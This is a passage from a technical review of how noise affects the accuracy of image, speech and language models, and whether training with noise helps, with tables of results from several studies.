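The model with the largest patches rose by 327 places, but it lost the most accuracy of the three and was still the least accurate under noise. It started low, so it had many more models to overtake than the model with the smallest patches, which could have risen by at most 144 places. In all nine comparisons of neighbouring patch sizes in the main results, with the same recipe and resolution, the smaller patch gave higher accuracy under noise. The rise in rank is not a good reason to choose large patches for noisy images.

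The evidence that lower resolution helps is stronger. In nine of 12 pairs of models that differed only in resolution, the lower-resolution model was more accurate on noisy images, even though the higher-resolution model was always more accurate on clean ones. The proposed explanation is that shrinking an image averages its noise. Going from 384 to 224 pixels across reduces the noise variance to about a third. This works only if the noise is in the image before resizing, as camera noise is. If noise of the same σ is added after resizing, the larger image has the advantage, as in randomised smoothing.

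Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five smaller datasets and found that wider first-layer filters and lower resolutions did tend to improve accuracy on noisy images. These experiments are more convincing than the ranks because they changed one design choice at a time and measured accuracy directly.

Replacing maximum pooling with average pooling near the input also helped. Pooling reduces a small group of values to one, either their maximum or their average. If four equal values have independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², their average has an error variance of σ²/4. The maximum tends to pick the value with the largest upward error, so it is about 1.03σ too high on average, and its mean squared error is 1.55σ², about six times as large. Average pooling raised accuracy on noisy test images in all five datasets. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft but only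 from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds.

Input scaling may also matter. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a mean from the pixel values and divides by a constant. CLIP models use constants of about 0.27, while many other transformers use 0.5. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six CLIP models to recognise pet breeds, switching to 0.5 raised accuracy on noisy images by 6.5 to 21.6 points. They point out that dividing by a smaller number makes the noise larger. But it makes the image larger by the same factor, so this doesn't fully explain the effect.

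### Noise shaped like the expected damage

Noise inside a network can be structured to disturb some combinations of activations more than others. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from neuroscience, where the activity of brain cells varies even when an animal sees the same image repeatedly.

They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They recorded how a type of image damage, such as motion blur, changed the activations in the second layer, and calculated the covariance matrix C of those changes, which describes how much each activation varied and which ones varied together. Next, they added Gaussian noise with covariance C to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. They compared this with noise that kept each activation's variance but not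 the correlations, and with equal, independent noise on all activations. All three types of noise had the same average variance.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on images damaged at severity 4 of 5.

| Test images | Full structure | Variances only | Equal noise | No added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82 | 70 | 62 | 59 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 82 | 72 | 69 | 57 |
| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
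| Low contrast | 49 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

Structure can help so much because it concentrates the noise in the directions that matter. Suppose that a layer has 100 activations and that blur moves them in only five directions. Equal noise with a variance of 0.5 per activation has a total variance of 50, but only 0.5 in each of those five directions. Structured noise can put all 50 into them, giving each a variance of 10. This prepares the later layers for large changes in those directions without disturbing the other directions.

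This is matched training inside the network, so its usefulness depends on knowing what damage to expect. Training with noise modelled on one kind of image damage gave little protection against most other kinds, although training with Gaussian noise helped against salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa. Stronger structured noise also reduced accuracy on clean images.

The comparison gives structured noise an advantage because only that version used the full pattern of changes caused by the damaged images. An engineer who already has those images could train on them instead. Preble and colleagues tested this alternative for adversarial attacks, and adversarial training did better, with 74% accuracy under one attack against 57% for their method, which they describe as a proof of concept. Structured noise also did better in an additional test on a small vision transformer, but that test used only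 one kind of attack and four runs.

### Do larger models still need noise training?

Larger models appear to lose much less accuracy to noise, based on the results that Kim and colleagues collected. The table compares transformers with about 6 million to about 300 million weights. All have the same patch size and resolution and were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
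|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.5 | 40.3 | 35.1 |
| Small | 81.4 | 62.4 | 19.0 |
| Base | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 |
| Large | 85.8 | 76.6 | 9.2 |

More training data also helped. A base model trained only on the standard ImageNet collection scored 62.2% in noise, nine points below the one pretrained on the larger collection. The noise was strong, and even the large model lost nine points.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are trained on still larger image collections. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain so many damaged images, but it lists noise among the corruptions that affect them more.

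*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models, most with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 49 kinds of image change. The models often stayed accurate even under severe noise. Changes to an image's geometry or resolution lowered accuracy far more, by up to 34 points, and even mild glass blur lowered it by about eight points on average.

Model size predicted robustness poorly across model families. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters lost on average 3.9% of the benefit it got from seeing the image, while an InternVL model with 14 billion lost 6.0%. This is consistent with the trend among the transformers above because those came from one family.

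In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), accuracy on a set of questions about photographs barely changed as Gaussian noise increased. An unmodified multimodal model scored 59.3%, 60.9% and 58.3% at three increasing noise levels. Attempts to recover the damaged image features or adapt the model to them changed these scores by less than two points.

A flat curve like this can be misleading, because a model may answer correctly without using much of the image. Saxena and colleagues found that removing the image lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 points on a test of visual perception, but by only 7 to 17 on a test of expert reasoning, so noise can't lower accuracy much on the second test. Similarly, *Response Wide Shut?* found that corruption harmed a model's internal image features more than its answers, because much of the visual information never reached the answers. Robustness tests for these models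 are also fairly new, so *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) had to create its own by adapting the ImageNet-C approach.

None of these tests compared the same large model with and without noise training. The closest evidence comes from the alternating schedule on ViT-B/16, a pretrained but much smaller model. Gaussian noise lowered its error on corrupted images by 3.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, but by less when the rest of its training was better (1.6 points with AugMix and 0.8 with SAM).

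## Do the findings hold for speech and language models?

Speech recognition closely resembles the image experiments, because a recording is also a long list of numbers and researchers can add noise to it at any strength. But text has no natural noise level σ, because there is no way to change a word by 1%.

### Noise in decibels

Speech researchers usually give the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

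SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power).

At an SNR of 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB they have equal power, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so lowering the SNR by 5 dB makes the noise's amplitude about 1.8 times as large. Stronger noise means a lower SNR, so training above the test noise level means training at a lower SNR than expected at test.

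To make a noisy recording, Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under Noise*, multiply a noise recording by

α = √(10^(−SNR/10) × speech energy / noise energy)

and add it to the speech. If the two recordings have equal energy, α is 0.32 for an SNR of 10 dB and 1.8 for −5 dB.

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the output contains enough extra words.

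### An early grid for speech

*Noisy training for deep neural networks in speech recognition* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2015) varied the noise in both training and testing, adding seven kinds of noise to the test recordings. Its network was far smaller than today's, with four hidden layers and about 80 hours of clean training speech. Without noise training, the error rate was 4.3% on clean speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, it was 46.5% with white noise, 22.2% with restaurant noise, 14.3% with cafeteria noise and only 5.4% with car noise. White noise covers all frequencies, whereas car noise is mostly a low rumble that leaves most of the speech intact.

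They then trained networks with white noise at levels from 5 to 30 dB and tested them from 5 to 25 dB. Matched training brought the largest improvement on speech with white noise. But the levels were 5 dB apart, so the experiment could easily have missed a best training noise 40% stronger than the test noise, like the one Jacobson and colleagues found for noisy weights. For the 5 dB test, there was also no network trained with stronger noise to compare.

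Accuracy on clean speech always fell. Training at 5 dB raised the error rate on clean speech about tenfold, to roughly 43%. Mixing white noise with a second kind and leaving some of the training recordings clean removed most of this loss and also improved results on noisy speech.

Transfer to other noises depended on how similar they were to the training noise. Training on white noise helped with cafeteria noise if it was mild, but not with car noise. Training on car noise helped with cafeteria noise but not with white noise. Training on white and car noise together, at 15 dB, reduced errors in almost every noisy test, including tests with the five kinds of noise absent from training.

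Yin, Liu and colleagues also varied the SNR around an average of 15 dB. A standard deviation of 10 dB worked best for the kinds of noise used in training. For unfamiliar noise, they recommend a standard deviation of at most 0.1 dB, which changes the noise amplitude by about 1% and so keeps it nearly constant. The best value was 0.01 dB for car noise and 1 dB for bus noise, but even 1 dB changes the amplitude by only about 12%.

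### Current speech recognisers

*Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent speech recognisers on NOIZEUS, a collection of noisy English speech. The table gives their word error rates in per cent.

| | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.5 | 18.5 | 24.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o-transcribe | 2.6 | 6.2 | 20.6 | 62.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 34.7 |
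| Qwen3-ASR | 2.0 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 24.0 |
| Mega-ASR | 0.9 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 19.8 |

Performance in mild noise does not reliably predict performance in strong noise. Qwen2.5-Omni, another model in the comparison, tied with Mega-ASR at 15 dB but had an error rate of 54.9% at 0 dB.

Mega-ASR is Qwen3-ASR trained further on about two million artificially damaged recordings, many of which combined noise with echo, distance or dropouts. The last two rows therefore show the model before and after this training, although the training also included reinforcement learning. Errors fell by about a fifth at noise levels from 10 dB down to 0 dB. The researchers left out recordings with error rates above 70% because these made training unstable. Mega-ASR lost some accuracy on clean speech, so they added a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original Qwen3-ASR.

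How hard a test is depends on more than its SNR. On NOIZEUS at 0 dB, Xie and colleagues measured error rates of 39.0% for Parakeet-v3 and 38.5% for Canary-1B-v2. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports 4.8% and 5.1% for the same two models, also at 0 dB, with music and noise added to a different collection of speech. In that paper, Canary's error rate was slightly lower at 25 dB (2.01%) than at 100 dB (2.18%). The paper attributes this to noisy training data, but the difference is only about one word in 600.

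Pranida and colleagues compared clean and noisy training more directly. They fine-tuned Whisper on about 60 hours of Sundanese, a language of western Java, either clean or with background sounds at SNRs from −20 to 20 dB. The test noises were of kinds absent from training. These are the error rates for the large-v3 model:

| Test SNR | −10 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB | 20 dB | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
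| Clean training | 79.1 | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Noisy training | 32.2 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

Noisy training helped a great deal in strong noise but slightly hurt performance at 10 dB and above. For Javanese, the same model did equally well with noisy and clean training at a level between 10 and 15 dB. But at −20 dB, the Javanese error rate was 219% after noisy training and 119% after clean training, so the noise-trained model must have added many words that weren't spoken. The experiment used only one noisy mixture, so it can't show which training level is best.

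Removing noise before speech recognition can increase errors. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026), Whisper had an error rate of 50.7% on a difficult set of clean spoken commands and 53.1% with noise at about 10 dB. After a speech-enhancement network cleaned the noisy recordings, the error rate rose to 64.7%, although the cleaned audio scored higher on a standard measure of perceived quality. A likely reason is that Whisper's training data contain plenty of noisy speech but little speech with the distortions this network leaves.

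Noise can also reverse the ranking of systems that interpret speech. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), Gemini was 90.4% accurate at judging the sentiment of clean spoken sentences, two points ahead of a system that transcribed them with Whisper and passed the text to a language model. With many people talking in the background at 0 dB, Gemini fell to 80.2%, more than five points behind. The paper attributes this to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio, but it compares finished systems, which differ in other ways that may also matter.

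### What a noise level means in text

Typos delete, add, swap or replace characters. Other text noise deletes or shuffles words, or introduces grammar errors such as "they was". A language model reads text as tokens, and a single wrong letter can turn one common token into several rare ones. Even a one-letter typo can therefore change the network's input a lot, so the small-noise theory of regularisation doesn't apply directly.

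Researchers usually set the noise level as the share of characters or words they alter, but they may also alter only some of the examples. If 40% of the training examples have typos in 10% of their words, only 4% of all words are wrong. Two experiments that both report 40% noise can therefore differ greatly in how much of the text they alter.

Li and Sen, in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-Tuning*, corrupted the fine-tuning data of five language models on four tasks. Wrong labels generally did the most harm, while typos and grammar errors occasionally helped slightly by regularising the model. The April 2026 version gives scores for three models and three tasks. The table shows the results for question answering and review sentiment at the highest noise level, 40%.

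| | Clean training | Wrong labels | Typos | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

The comparison exaggerates the difference between wrong labels and input noise. The 40% appears to be the share of examples affected. A wrong label replaces the whole answer, whereas the typos changed about 10% of the words in an input and the grammar errors about 15%. Wrong labels are probably still worse, because they teach the model a wrong answer, while a review with typos still has the right label.

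The regularising benefit is weak. Across all tasks and noise levels, training with typos or grammar errors beat clean training in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what one would expect if the noise had no effect. The best evidence for a real benefit is Qwen2's question answering, which improved in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The scores are also erratic. Llama-2's question answering fell to 52.2 with 30% wrong labels but only to 73.9 with 40%, and GPT-2's large gain in the table appeared at 40% typos but not at 20% or 30%.

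Random noise may matter even less in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that the noise had little effect on how well GPT-2 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters predicted the next token.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites earlier work in which single-character typos at test time lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 43.7% to 38.6%. Lacalamita (2026) measured how much rewording a prompt changed the answers of three language models. Stronger changes to the prompt shifted the answers more, and changes to grammar had little effect.

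### Noise on the word embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and researchers can add noise to those numbers at any strength. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, did this during instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model on example requests and answers. They drew a random value between −1 and 1 for every number and multiplied it by

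α/√(Ld),

where L is the number of tokens, d is the length of each embedding and α sets the noise level. The noise has a total length of about α/√3 however long the text is, so each token in a longer text receives weaker noise. With α = 5, 500 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, no value moves by more than 0.0035.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama-2-7B won 29.8% of the comparisons after tuning on the Alpaca dataset without noise, and 64.7% after tuning on it with noise. On three other tuning datasets, noise raised the win rate by 8 to 9 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

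The noise also made the answers longer, and people and AI judges tend to prefer long answers. Jain and colleagues argue that length can't explain the whole gain and that the noise reduced overfitting. The model tuned with noise fitted its training answers less closely and predicted answers from a different dataset slightly better. This is consistent with the regularising effect of noise in other settings, but it isn't evidence of robustness to noise, because the researchers didn't add noise to the test requests.

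Later gains have been smaller or absent in some settings. In *TACOS* (2025), embedding noise raised Llama-2-7B's win rate on a later version of the same test from 8.1% to a little over 9%. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) combined the noise with another tuning method and found that win rates generally improved, by 13 points on one dataset. But in *Retro-li* (2024), which studied a model that looks up related passages as it reads, no version of the noise improved text prediction on average over several training runs. The shape of the noise seems to matter little. Yadav found in *Understanding and Improving Noisy Embedding Techniques in Instruction Finetuning* that uniform and Gaussian noise performed comparably.

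### Training on noisy instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, came closest to a train-by-test grid for text. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions, usually changing 25% of the words. They fine-tuned four models with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the instructions corrupted, then tested each fine-tuned version at the same five percentages. The table shows some of Llama-3.1-70B's accuracies (%) on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

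| Instructions corrupted in training | Test: 0% corrupted | Test: 50% | Test: 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 75.8 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
| 0% | 78.1 | 74.9 | 71.4 |
| 50% | 78.0 | 74.8 | 71.6 |
| 100% | 78.6 | 75.6 | 72.8 |

Training with every instruction corrupted gave the best results in every test condition, including clean tests. On fully corrupted tests, it raised the score by 1.4 points, while the corruption itself lowered it by 6.7. For the other three models, the corresponding gain on MMLU was at most half a point.

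This grid varies how many instructions are noisy, not how noisy each one is. A test with half its instructions corrupted is a mixture of clean and noisy questions, so its score should be midway between the scores on the all-clean and all-noisy tests. After clean training, the score is 74.9, close to the midpoint of 74.75. The five test columns therefore contain only two separate conditions, clean and noisy. As with clean and noisy images, matching the share of noisy instructions in training to the share in the test has no obvious advantage.

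The largest benefit was on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.9% on corrupted instructions before any tuning, 50.6% after tuning on clean instructions and 54.8% after tuning with half of them corrupted. Tuning with noise therefore avoided the loss of robustness caused by clean tuning, but didn't make the model more robust than it was before tuning. The paper suggests that larger models benefited more, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen gained almost nothing on either test.

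The GSM8K results with corrupted instructions can't be right. Before tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 79.9% when all instructions were clean, 12.5% when a quarter were corrupted and 42.7% when all were corrupted. With a quarter corrupted, it should have scored about 60% even if it got every corrupted question wrong. Something probably went wrong in the scoring.

In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues varied the strength of the noise by shuffling between 0 and 100% of the words in each training instruction. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 60.5% and 62.4% on BBH, with no clear trend and a spread of about one point between runs. Even complete shuffling did no measurable harm, perhaps because the rest of each example made the task clear. But they tested the model only on clean instructions. There is still no full grid for text that varies the strength of the corruption in both training and testing.

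Another option is to repair the instruction before the model follows it. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) has a language model correct the instruction up to five times, stopping once nothing changes. According to Alajrami and colleagues, this worked better than combining several versions of the instruction or training the model to represent clean and noisy versions similarly. Repair may be safer for text than for speech because it produces ordinary sentences familiar to the model, whereas repairing audio can add new distortions.

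### Errors in the reasoning

Language models often solve a problem in written steps, so an early mistake can cause errors in later steps. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. Wrong arithmetic, such as 3 + 4 = 8, lowered accuracy by 18 points on average. Changing the units lowered it by 9 points, though some questions didn't specify the units for the answer. A false claim attributed to the problem's author lowered it by 3 points, missing steps by 2, and irrelevant remarks by less than 1.

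The table shows the effect of wrong arithmetic on the eight models with published sizes.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct steps (%) | Wrong arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 96 | 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 98 | 69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 99 | 94 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 99 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 675 | 97 | 89 |
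| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685 | 98 | 92 |

Models with more than 100 billion parameters were far more robust than the small ones, but among these large models, robustness did not improve further with size. Each test had only 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The paper's trend line through all 13 models relies on guessed sizes for several commercial ones.

The larger models often detected the error. Gemini 3 Flash corrected a wrong sum and labeled it a typo, while GPT-4o mini carried a similar mistake through to its answer. None of the models received special training on corrupted reasoning for this experiment, so much of this robustness can come with scale and ordinary training. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite AdvChain, which improves robustness by fine-tuning on corrupted reasoning, but they didn't test whether it would still help the larger models.
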